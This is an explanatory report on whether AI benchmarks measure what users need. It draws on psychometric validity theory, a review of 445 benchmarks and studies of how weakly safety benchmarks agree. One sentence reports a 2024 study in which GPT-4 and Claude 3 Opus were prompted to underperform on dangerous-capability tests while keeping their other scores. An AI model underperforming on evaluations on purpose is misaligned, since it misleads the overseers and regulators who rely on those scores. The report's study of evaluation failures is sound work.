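# Do AI benchmarks measure what people ask for when they use AI?

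## What it means for a benchmark to measure the right thing

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks or questions, called items, and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers run new models on benchmarks to see whether they have improved, and buyers, journalists and regulators read the scores as evidence of what a system can do. Most of these readers want to know about something they cannot observe directly, such as how well a model reasons or how useful it will be to its users. Psychologists call a hidden property of this kind a construct. The score is a proxy for the construct, a measurable stand-in. A ruler measures length directly, but *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that a benchmark measures an abstract construct only indirectly and that no definite metric for the construct exists. A benchmark's construct validity is the extent to which its scores support claims about the construct.

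### GSM8K and its parts

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems from OpenAI, and for years it was a standard test of language models. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, paid people to write the problems from scratch and kept about 1,000 of them for testing. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a problem was included only if a second group of contractors got the same answer as its writer. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one published sample, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people, including herself. Half of them drink three sodas each, two drink four each, and one drinks five. The task is to work out how many sodas are left.

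*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides GSM8K into a construct, a task and a metric. The construct, which the review calls a "phenomenon", is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is the same as the one in the key.

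Exact-match grading is easy to run and doesn't depend on a grader's taste, but it relies heavily on the answer key being correct. In the problem about Tina's party, the guests drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36 sodas, which leaves 14. The key gives 11 because the worked solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number of sodas drunk, so a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

Such errors are rare. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contained errors bad enough to break them. *KisMATH* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning in language models, checked 1,000 test problems against the answers of OpenAI's o3 model and found 11 wrong keys and 9 ambiguous questions, which roughly supports that estimate. But rare errors matter more as models improve. On most of the older, nearly solved benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*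 (2025), wrong labels and bad questions accounted for more than half of the apparent model errors.

Anyone can correct a wrong answer in the key in a minute, but working out what a score of, say, 98 percent on the corrected set would show is much harder. Exact-match grading checks only the final number, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

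### What psychologists worked out

Psychologists faced this problem with tests of intelligence and personality. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association decided what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of the committee's members, explains its main new idea.

Sometimes a tester cares only about a later result. An employer doesn't care whether an applicant can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict how well the applicant will do the job. A test's *predictive validity* is how well its scores predict the later result. A coding benchmark has it if models with higher scores go on to fix more bugs for the firms that deploy them.

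In other cases the tester cares about the tested behaviour itself, so the items must be a fair sample of all such behaviour. This is called *content validity*. Cronbach and Meehl wanted the tester to define the full set of possible items first and then sample from it systematically. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes how an AI benchmark can fall short of this. A test of "agentic tool use" (how well a model operates other software) might count only whether the model's calls to that software succeed, because a program can score that part.

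*Construct validity* applies when neither route is open, because no later result and no list of tasks fully defines the quality being measured. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate it with an invented test, X. Suppose that scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures move together perfectly, and 0 means there is no linear relation between them.) That correlation is enough if X is used only to predict sweating. A claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, since X might equally measure academic ambition. Suppose the tester then finds that X correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of "tenseness", but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which should be related to X if it measured ambition. No single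 correlation shows that X measures anxiety, but a theory of anxiety fits the whole pattern, including the correlations that did not appear. The claim that GSM8K measures reasoning needs the same kind of support.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives a procedure for this search. The tester measures several traits, each by several methods, and tabulates every correlation. Different measures of one trait should agree, which is called *convergent validity*. For example, two benchmarks of honesty should rank models in much the same order. Measures of one trait should also agree with each other more than with measures of other traits, which is called *discriminant validity*. If an honesty benchmark ranks models in the same order as a general-knowledge quiz, it may be measuring knowledge instead of honesty.

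Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failed test is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with a subtest of ordinary mental alertness that used a similar kind of task. The correlations therefore provided no evidence of a separate social intelligence. From cases like this one, Campbell and Fiske also warned that every test combines a trait with a method, so two sets of scores can agree simply because the tests share a format.

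*Ecological validity* is how closely test conditions resemble the conditions of real use. A medical benchmark that gives the model a tidy case history and four answer options has low ecological validity if the model will be answering worried people who type half-remembered symptoms. Ecological validity is easy to confuse with predictive validity, which is how well a test forecasts performance. The employer's block test looks nothing like the job but may still forecast performance well. An unrealistic test can therefore be useful, but someone has to show that it is. Consistent scores are not enough to show that a benchmark is valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out part of the construct.

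### One score, several claims

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in a 1989 handbook chapter and again in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) against sorting tests, which would include benchmarks, into valid and invalid ones. He held that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) describes validity as "a matter of degree, not all or none".

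Suppose a model scores 98 percent on GSM8K. Readers might conclude that it can solve grade-school word problems, that it reasons logically, or that it would make a good tutor for a ten-year-old. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for the first conclusion but ask for more clarity when scores are interpreted as evidence of logical reasoning. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) also object to using exam scores to support claims about general reasoning. In their example, a strong maths score might reflect broad reasoning ability or just skill at taking maths tests. The GSM8K score gives almost no support for the conclusion about tutoring, because no item involves finding out where a child went wrong.

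Messick names two ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct raises or lowers scores. GSM8K has both problems when it is read as a test of reasoning. It is narrow because every item is a short calculation with one numerical answer. Early models also lost points for arithmetic errors, regardless of how well they reasoned, which is why Cobbe and colleagues gave theirs a calculator. Familiarity with the items can also inflate scores. Messick noted that a reading test is too easy for someone who already knows the passage. Bean and colleagues report that performance dropped significantly on a new set of similar questions, probably because GSM8K's items had leaked into training data.

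All this theory grew up around human test-takers. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people", and it is not obvious what the corresponding attribute of a language model would be. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three answers:

- Denny Borsboom's causal account is the strictest. The attribute must really exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, because research into their inner workings has mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition.
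- Messick's account, which Michael Kane later refined, drops the question of existence and considers only whether evidence supports the inferences people draw from a score. The price is that "reasoning" itself stays rather vague.
- On Cronbach and Meehl's account, which Freiesleben prefers, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of expected relations. One leading theory of human abilities links reasoning to tasks such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, and also to neighbouring abilities such as working memory. A benchmark with a single type of task cannot capture a pattern like that.

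Freiesleben grants that the network for models may turn out to differ from the one for humans. Researchers can study whether a benchmark tracks what users want without settling this dispute. Messick's rule is enough for that purpose. It requires them to state the claim and then look for evidence for it.

### What people need, what they type, and what would satisfy them

In a GSM8K item, the imaginary asker needs a number, the problem text contains everything required to find it, and an answer succeeds if it matches the number in the key. Most everyday requests lack this match between what a person needs, what they give the system, and what counts as success, so this report uses a separate term for each. The *need* is the change in their situation that a person wants. The *expression* is the words the person gives the system and anything attached to them. *Satisfaction* is whatever would have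 to be true of the answer, or follow from it, for it to meet the need.

Suppose a tenant's boiler has been broken for nine days. She pastes a 300-word email to her landlord into a chatbot and types "make this shorter". Her need is a working boiler and, preferably, to stay on good terms with her landlord. Her expression of that need is the draft and the instruction to shorten it. An answer satisfies the need if she can send it as it stands and the landlord books a repair, so it should keep the dates and the request, and be firm without being hostile.

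A benchmark for shortening text that takes all its items from news articles could miss the need of a user who wants to shorten a text to get someone else to act. News summaries are useful to some people, but they don't have to get anyone to act. If someone uses the score to support a claim about help with everyday writing, the claim has a content validity problem.

Suppose the makers notice this and collect real letters from tenants. They can still miss how people express their requests if they spell out each one in full, such as "Keep it under 100 words, keep all the dates, keep the demand for a repair, and be polite but firm." A model might follow that instruction perfectly and do badly with "make this shorter", where it mainly has to work out what to keep. This weakness is ecological because the test no longer resembles real use.

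Even with the right letters and the right three words, the scoring can fail to measure satisfaction. If the rule rewards brevity and overlap with a reference version, a 60-word email that omits the date of the first complaint may score very well, even though it would leave the tenant with less evidence to cite when the landlord stalls.

Even a careful user's words may not fully express what she needs. Deborah Raji and four co-authors observe in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that understanding language requires a model of the speaker's state of mind, which the words alone do not supply. It is also hard to check whether an answer met the need. The tenant's own rating is the natural measure, but it can be wrong, since she may love an email that her landlord ignores. Cronbach and Meehl write that "in some situations the criterion is no more valid than the test".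 In their example, a tester might check a test of "compulsive rigidity" against the ratings of a psychiatrist who called a patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter.

### Can a finite benchmark stand for general ability?

The title of the 2021 paper comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. After walking through many rooms of miscellaneous things, he finds a door marked "everything else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues compare the museum with two benchmarks. ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine language tasks. Researchers came to treat progress on them as progress towards general understanding of images and language.

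A dataset always tests something specific, because it is finite and its contents depend on who assembled it, from what material and for what purpose. Adding more data does not change that. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes the argument that presenting such a dataset as general-purpose "is ultimately dangerous and deceptive". Doing so steers research towards the wrong tasks, hides the biases in the data and encourages people to use models where nobody has shown that they work.

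Raji and colleagues object to calling benchmarks "general". They do not deny that benchmarks are useful, and they accept a benchmark with a well-scoped task if the claims made for it are no broader than that task.

A finite test can represent a much larger set of tasks if that set is defined, just as a poll of 1,000 voters can represent millions because they form a definite population. But nobody has a list of the tasks that make up general ability, and Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points to a collection of some 70 definitions of intelligence. Benchmarks of general ability therefore can't meet Cronbach and Meehl's condition for content validity, which is to define the universe of tasks and then sample from it.

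Psychologists can still measure general ability in people with finite tests, because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. A modest sample of tasks therefore carries information about the rest. If models' scores were correlated in the same way, a finite benchmark could be fair evidence of a broad ability. Researchers would have to show that correlation in models, since calling a benchmark "general" is not evidence of it.

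A benchmark that doesn't measure broad capability may still show whether a particular change to a model made a difference, as *EvalSafetyGap* observes. For example, Cobbe and colleagues, who introduced GSM8K, used it to test a method in which a model writes many solutions and a second model picks the most promising one. They found that the method helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. That comparison holds for school maths problems whether or not GSM8K measures reasoning in general. Some later critics go further than Raji and colleagues did. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that the lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks largely useless, which seems too strong given that they can still support comparisons like this one.

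The requests people make of a deployed assistant are far more varied than school arithmetic problems, but they still form a definite, though enormous, set that researchers can sample. So the case against general benchmarks does not rule out a benchmark of usefulness, provided its makers specify whose requests they mean.

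## How an idea is turned into tasks and scores

Suppose a company builds a benchmark to measure how useful AI models are to tenants who want help writing to their landlords. It has to decide what "useful" means, what the model must do, which letters to include, how to score the answers and what to tell readers about the scores. A mistake at one step carries over into later steps, and readers can't see it in the final percentage.

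### From a loose idea to a definition

Political scientists have spent decades measuring ideas as vague as democracy. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier to the testing of AI systems. The framework starts with the *background concept*, everything people might mean by a word such as "useful". Testers narrow this to a *systematized concept*, an explicit definition that links the idea to things someone could observe. They then build *measurement instruments*, such as scoring rules and guidelines for human graders, and use them to produce the *measurements*.

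The worked example is a test for text that demeans social groups. That could cover any group and many kinds of insult, so the testers first choose some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They also adopt a general definition, such as text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations". Nobody can count those associations reliably, so the testers use research in linguistics and social psychology to find patterns that a reader can spot in a sentence, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They count how often each pattern occurs in an answer and add up the counts. They choose an instrument only after they have settled these steps, and it might be a team of trained annotators.

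Finishing the definition first lets people who can't read code argue about it. A disabled reader might object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". A software auditor might find a bug that drops one of the patterns from the total. Fixing the bug would not address the reader's objection, because the program would still count only the patterns on the list.

Benchmark makers often go straight from a broad idea to a test without defining precisely what they want to measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, describe stereotypes only in general terms and rely on crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, to interpret the description. Wallach and colleagues point out that crowdworkers may disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. The score then mixes their different answers.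 Makers of mathematical reasoning tests also interpret the concept differently. The makers of MATH had "problem-solving abilities" in mind, while the makers of FrontierMath were thinking of contributions to mathematical research.

Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) say in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* that a good definition is hard and expensive to write, which is a practical reason for skipping it. They had OpenAI's o3 model draft definitions in two ways and asked an expert to mark them out of five, along with a published definition of hate-based rhetoric that they had rewritten in the same format. The published definition got 1 for each of clarity, connection to things a tester can observe, and detail. Both AI drafts got 1, 2 and 3 respectively. This is thin evidence about whether people or models write better definitions, because one expert, who was also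 a co-author, did all the marking for that concept, and the rewriting may have made the published definition worse. It does suggest that a benchmark can have a written definition that a tester couldn't use.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark makers take these steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened the titles and abstracts and left 522. A team of 29 experts reviewed those by hand and kept 445. In a check on 50 papers, the model wrongly dropped one of the nine that belonged in the review.

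Each paper had one main reviewer, who answered a fixed list of questions about it. For a random 46 papers, a second reviewer answered the questions independently. The two gave the same answer 68.1 percent of the time on average, but some of that agreement would come from luck. The team therefore also calculated a corrected figure, the Brennan–Prediger kappa. If P is the share of papers on which two reviewers agree and k is the number of possible answers, then

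kappa = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Kappa would be about 0 if reviewers picked answers at random and 1 if they always agreed. The mean over all the questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues describe as moderate. The table lists each main result with the kappa for the question behind it.

| Step | Result | Share | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Makers define the construct | 78.2% | 0.07 |
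| Definition | The definition is contested (of those given) | 47.8% | 0.32 |
| Task | Complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 0.15 |
| Task | Constructed tasks, at least in part | 40.7% | 0.15 |
| Metric | Exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% | 0.51 |
| Metric | Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported |
| Claim | Makers offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 0.31 |

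The 78.2 percent in the first row is a rough figure. Whether a paper defines its construct is a yes-or-no question, and the two reviewers agreed on it for only 53.7 percent of the papers, hardly better than if they had tossed coins. The figures for realistic tasks are also rough. The review can support "most" and "few" on these points, but not much more precision.

The review covers only papers from six conferences, up to 2024. It therefore misses benchmarks from the past two years, tests that AI companies release on their own, and tests published in specialist journals. The reviewers also mostly recorded what the benchmark makers had written down, so a benchmark with no published justification may still be valid.

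A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault either. People disagree about what makes an answer "harmless", but a benchmark maker who picks one meaning and states it at least tells readers what the score covers. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), blurs the difference between contested and unclear definitions by treating around half of the benchmarks as lacking clear definitions. The exact share of contested definitions is uncertain because Bean and colleagues give 47.8 percent in their main text, but the counts in their appendix, 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, work out at about 53 percent.

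In 61.2 percent of the benchmarks, the makers treat the construct as a set of abilities. To show "agentic capabilities" on one benchmark, for instance, a model has to recognise what a user intends and produce output in a set structure. Bean and colleagues recommend scoring each part separately, since a single total can't show which part the model failed.

### From definition to task

The reviewers sorted tasks by how closely they resemble real use. Turning a plain-language question into a working database query is a complete real-world task, because people use models for that. A shopping request collected from a real person but carried out on a mock website is partly real. Exam-style science questions are only representative of real work. Constructed tasks are things nobody would ask a model to do, such as reading an invented conversation and saying what each speaker believes.

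Constructed tasks are easy to control, but testers still have to check whether they predict real performance, and they rarely do. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 23 papers checked their results against those from a more realistic setting, for example by comparing a model's scores on medical exam questions with its performance when supporting doctors in practice. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2 percent of papers make such a comparison, but their appendix shows that most of these are 119 papers whose benchmarks the reviewers already considered realistic.

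This gap matters a great deal for a claim about usefulness. If the tenants' benchmark asked models to identify the politest of four letters, nobody could tell from the benchmark alone whether models with high scores write letters that get boilers repaired.

### Which items stand for the rest

Like Cronbach and Meehl, Wallach and colleagues want testers to define the population, the full set of possible items, before sampling from it. In their example of demeaning text, a tester who wants to know what a typical user will encounter should sample from ordinary use, while one who wants to build better safeguards might sample from deliberate attempts to provoke the system. The two testers could report very different rates of demeaning text for the same model without either having made a mistake.

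Benchmark makers often use whatever test items are easily available, which statisticians call convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues found that 27.0 percent of the benchmarks did this, while 17.1 percent used random sampling at least in part. They illustrate the problem with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students that AI developers have reused as a benchmark. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

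A problem simpler than those on the AIME shows how this affects a claim. Suppose a right-angled triangle has short sides of 20 and 21, and the task is to find the longest side. The squares, 400 and 441, add up to 841, and the square root of 841 is exactly 29. A surveyor might need the same calculation for sides of 1,847 and 2,316. The method is the same, but the squares add up to 8,775,265 and the root is about 2,962.3. A model could use the right method and still get the multiplication wrong. Tidy numbers can also help a solver catch a mistake, because an untidy result halfway through suggests starting again.

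The exam writers had good reason to choose easy numbers, because they wanted to compare students' mathematical ideas and not their long multiplication. If a developer uses the score to claim that a model can find the right method, the easy numbers help by removing a source of irrelevant errors. If the claim is that the model can solve the surveyor's problem unaided, the items are a biased sample, and adding 1,000 more from old exams wouldn't remove the bias. Bean and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models struggle with larger numbers. A test made only of exam problems couldn't show whether the latest models still do, but a tester could find out by keeping the problems and changing the numbers.

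Items can also carry clues that their makers never noticed. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes a model that identified collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It had learned to spot chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition and which appeared in most of the training images of collapsed lungs. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, the model's performance dropped by over 20 percent. A test on patients already treated was a poor guide to how well the model would do on patients who still needed a diagnosis.

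### From answers to a number

Exact matching is the most common way to score answers, and 40.7 percent of the benchmarks use nothing else. It works better for arithmetic than for writing letters. It can also understate a model's ability. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute, a model solves a logic puzzle but gets the complicated answer format wrong, so it looks worse at logic than it is. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

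A scoring rule can also make a model look better than it is. τ-bench is a benchmark for AI agents that serve customers under a company's rules. In one task, a customer asks for a refund on a flight, and the agent should look up the booking and decline if the ticket is non-refundable. The scoring program checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Someone who saw only the overall score might easily mistake such passes for modest competence. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately scored 38 percent on the airline tasks and 6 percent on the retail ones.

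Chance also affects scores. If a model gets 80 percent of 400 items right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 76 to 84 percent. A second model's score of 82 percent would not by itself show that it is better, although comparing the two models item by item might show whether it is. Only 16.0 percent of the reviewed benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests of the differences between models.

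How wide the interval should be depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which covers only the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which covers the wider universe of similar questions. A claim about the wider universe needs a wider interval, because a different draw of questions would have produced a different score. NIST tested 22 models and found that some pairs may differ significantly on the fixed set of questions but not in generalized accuracy. Even the wider interval doesn't account for an unrepresentative sample. If all 400 items came from calculator-free exams, the interval would describe performance only on problems like those.

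### From the number to a claim

Benchmark makers mostly keep their claims within their own definitions, though a vague definition is easy to stay within. The reviewers judged claims and definitions consistent in 435 papers and inconsistent in 18, and they agreed closely on this question (kappa 0.85). The result also suggests that a good deal of overclaiming happens later, when other people use the scores. The Oxford Internet Institute describes how a high mark on multiple-choice medical exams can turn into talk of "doctor-level" expertise, although passing exams is a small part of what doctors do. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that testers decide at the outset whether a claim concerns a construct, such as a doctor's judgement, or a criterion that the test measures directly, such as passing the exam.

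In the review, 53.4 percent of papers offer some evidence of construct validity. The standard was fairly low, since Bean and colleagues counted papers that used real-world tasks but also papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The share that tested their validity claims against independent data must be smaller.

### Why the shortcuts persist

Cheaper methods of writing definitions would help, but cost is not the only obstacle. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Maria Eriksson and six colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 110 critical studies. It reports that the people who build and use benchmarks get more credit for high scores than for careful measurement.

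Companies use benchmark scores as advertising. By one estimate in the review, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a well-known test of abstract reasoning. Many benchmarks come from industry and concentrate on tasks with high potential economic rewards. Academic researchers also have reason to chase scores, because journals and conferences favour papers that beat the previous best result. They also have to report results on the benchmarks that everyone else uses, even when a more specific one would suit their question better. It is therefore hard for a new benchmark to find users, even if it is carefully built. In a study of 3,765 benchmarks, only a small minority became widely used.

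Once a score matters this much, developers have reason to work on the score itself. Eriksson's team connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A developer who fears regulation might instead want a lower score, to make a model look less dangerous than it is. A 2024 study showed that researchers could prompt GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping up their scores on other tests.

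Eriksson's team found their studies by following citations from the 2021 paper by Raji and colleagues, and they kept only work whose main subject was the failings of benchmarks. Such a collection can show what goes wrong and why, but it can't show how many benchmarks commercial pressure has spoiled. The team's argument about incentives is still plausible, because it fits the pattern that Bean and colleagues found. Reused items and exact matching take little work and still produce a leaderboard score, whereas a follow-up study of real tenants would be slow and might show that the score meant little.

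## Whether benchmarks that share a label agree with each other

Following up with real tenants takes months, but testers can compare benchmarks as soon as they have scores for the same models. By Campbell and Fiske's rule, benchmarks of the same construct should agree with each other more than with benchmarks of other constructs. If two honesty benchmarks disagree, at least one may be measuring something else, or "honesty" may cover several things.

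### Comparing rankings

Suppose five models take three honesty benchmarks and a general-knowledge quiz. The table gives invented ranks, with 1 for the best model.

| Model | Honesty A | Honesty B | Honesty C | Knowledge quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how well two columns agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

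ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. Honesty A and Honesty B differ by one place on four models and agree on the fifth, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Each correlates only 0.3 with the quiz, as their makers would hope. Honesty C correlates 0.5 with A and 0.4 with B, but 0.9 with the quiz. Perhaps its items ask for obscure facts, and a model that doesn't know them gives wrong answers that look like lies.

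Five models are too few to support a firm conclusion. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 8 match Honesty A's ranking at least as well as Honesty B's does, so a random order would match this well about once in 15 tries.

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix can also show when tests agree because they share a format. Suppose a tester measures both honesty and knowledge, using a multiple-choice test and an essay test graded by a language model for each. If the two multiple-choice tests agree more closely than the two honesty tests do, the scores reflect format more than honesty.

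Rankings hide which items each model got right. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses that information. Its simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, gives each AI model m a single hidden ability θₘ and each item i a difficulty bᵢ. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ))).

The probability of a correct answer is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, about 73 percent when ability is one point higher, and about 27 percent when it is one point lower. To compare two benchmarks, a tester can fit the formula once with a single ability covering both and once with a separate ability for each, then see which version better predicts answers held back from the fitting. If separate abilities don't improve the predictions, one ability is enough to explain both sets of scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data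 Releases* (2026) cautions that testers using this kind of model need to check carefully that a single ability drives the answers.

### Results from 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They sorted the benchmarks into 11 concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal, mostly by their makers' descriptions. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the leading models scored too similarly, and four on which the answer format distorted the rankings. In bAbI, one of those dropped for its format, the instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52.

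The team calculated ρ for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, then compared the average for pairs within the same concept with the average for pairs from different concepts. Models from one family tend to resemble each other, so three versions of Llama are not three independent pieces of evidence. To account for this, the team resampled whole families when estimating the uncertainty.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed poorly. The average correlation between them was 0.29 lower than between capability benchmarks that shared a label. Among benchmarks of bias, refusal and safety detection (recognising harmful text), correlations were often near zero or negative. A developer could therefore report that a model ranks near the top on one bias benchmark, while a rival reports that the same model ranks near the bottom on another.

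The item-level analysis of the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items found a similar pattern. The team scored each set of predictions by its AUC, the probability that the formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Among pairs of benchmarks with the same label, using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.032 for safety and 0.012 for capability. Both gains are small, but the safety benchmarks again had less in common than the capability benchmarks.

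Benchmarks that share a label can agree weakly even if each is well built. Desai and colleagues compare safety with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together, and the total can still be useful. Safety concepts such as bias may also have loosely related parts, since a model can avoid insulting women and still give worse advice to people with foreign names. If so, a good score on one bias benchmark is poor evidence about the others.

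Among the capability benchmarks, by contrast, a reasoning benchmark correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks. Excluding summarisation, which was distinct from the other capabilities, benchmarks of the same capability correlated no more strongly on average than benchmarks of different capabilities. In the item-level analysis, modelling separate abilities helped slightly more for two reasoning benchmarks (0.016) than for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge one (0.011). GSM8K was one of the reasoning benchmarks, so these results make it harder to treat a high score on it as evidence of reasoning in particular.

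One likely explanation is that some models are better at nearly everything. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a very small model will do badly on both maths and medicine. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of this general ability, and suggest that future researchers subtract it from each benchmark's results to see whether reasoning and knowledge can then be told apart.

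The models are also a little old. The newest include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, and several generations of models have since overtaken them. But when the team split the models at October 2024, the gap between capability and safety benchmarks was larger in the newer half (0.38) than in the older half (0.21), so the disagreement among safety benchmarks doesn't seem to result from testing old, weak models.

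### How much of the agreement comes from format

Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should agree better than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse. On average, the correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

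They also tested the effect of the scoring method, using the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. For every pair, they tried to predict the correlation from whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, free answers with exact matching, or free answers graded by a language model). Format was about twice as strong a predictor as concept, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared to 0.138. When they reduced the formats to two, language-model grading and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

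That last result is less striking than it looks because, within this group of benchmarks, language models graded all but one of the refusal tests and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests. The tests graded by a language model were therefore almost the same set as the refusal tests. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test called SGBench-mcq, grouped with the other multiple-choice tests rather than the refusal tests. This is suggestive, but it is only one benchmark. The figures of 0.275 and 0.138 have the same problem to a lesser degree. The comparison of gender and race scores doesn't depend on this overlap, although benchmarks with different designs may also define bias differently.

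### BBQ and over-refusal

*BBQ* (2021), the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, covers nine kinds of social bias in a US context, including bias about age, religion and disability. Each item has a description of two people and a question that invites a stereotype. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. Nothing in the text answers this, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Other versions of the items add a sentence that contains the answer, and the model should then give that answer even if it goes against the stereotype.

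When the benchmark was new, the models answered at most 67.5 percent of the ambiguous items correctly, and up to 77 percent of their errors followed the stereotype. But a model may answer "John" to the question about Maria and John because it associates men with strength, or because it fails to detect that the text leaves the question open. A model that gets better at detecting this will score higher even if its associations haven't changed.

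To see which explanation fitted the scores better, Desai and colleagues took BBQ's average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtracted its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The same calculation for Honesty C in the invented table gives 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, which favours relabelling it as a knowledge test. The result for BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15 (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23), so it correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks.

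However, the bias benchmarks hardly agree with each other, so almost any test of careful reading might have correlated more with reasoning than with them. The result is a good reason not to treat BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias in general, but a weaker reason to call it a reasoning test. BBQ also has a bias score, which measures whether errors lean towards the stereotype, but developers report accuracy more often. Desai and colleagues list 11 model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Developers reported BBQ accuracy for three of them, and for two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was the only bias benchmark they reported.

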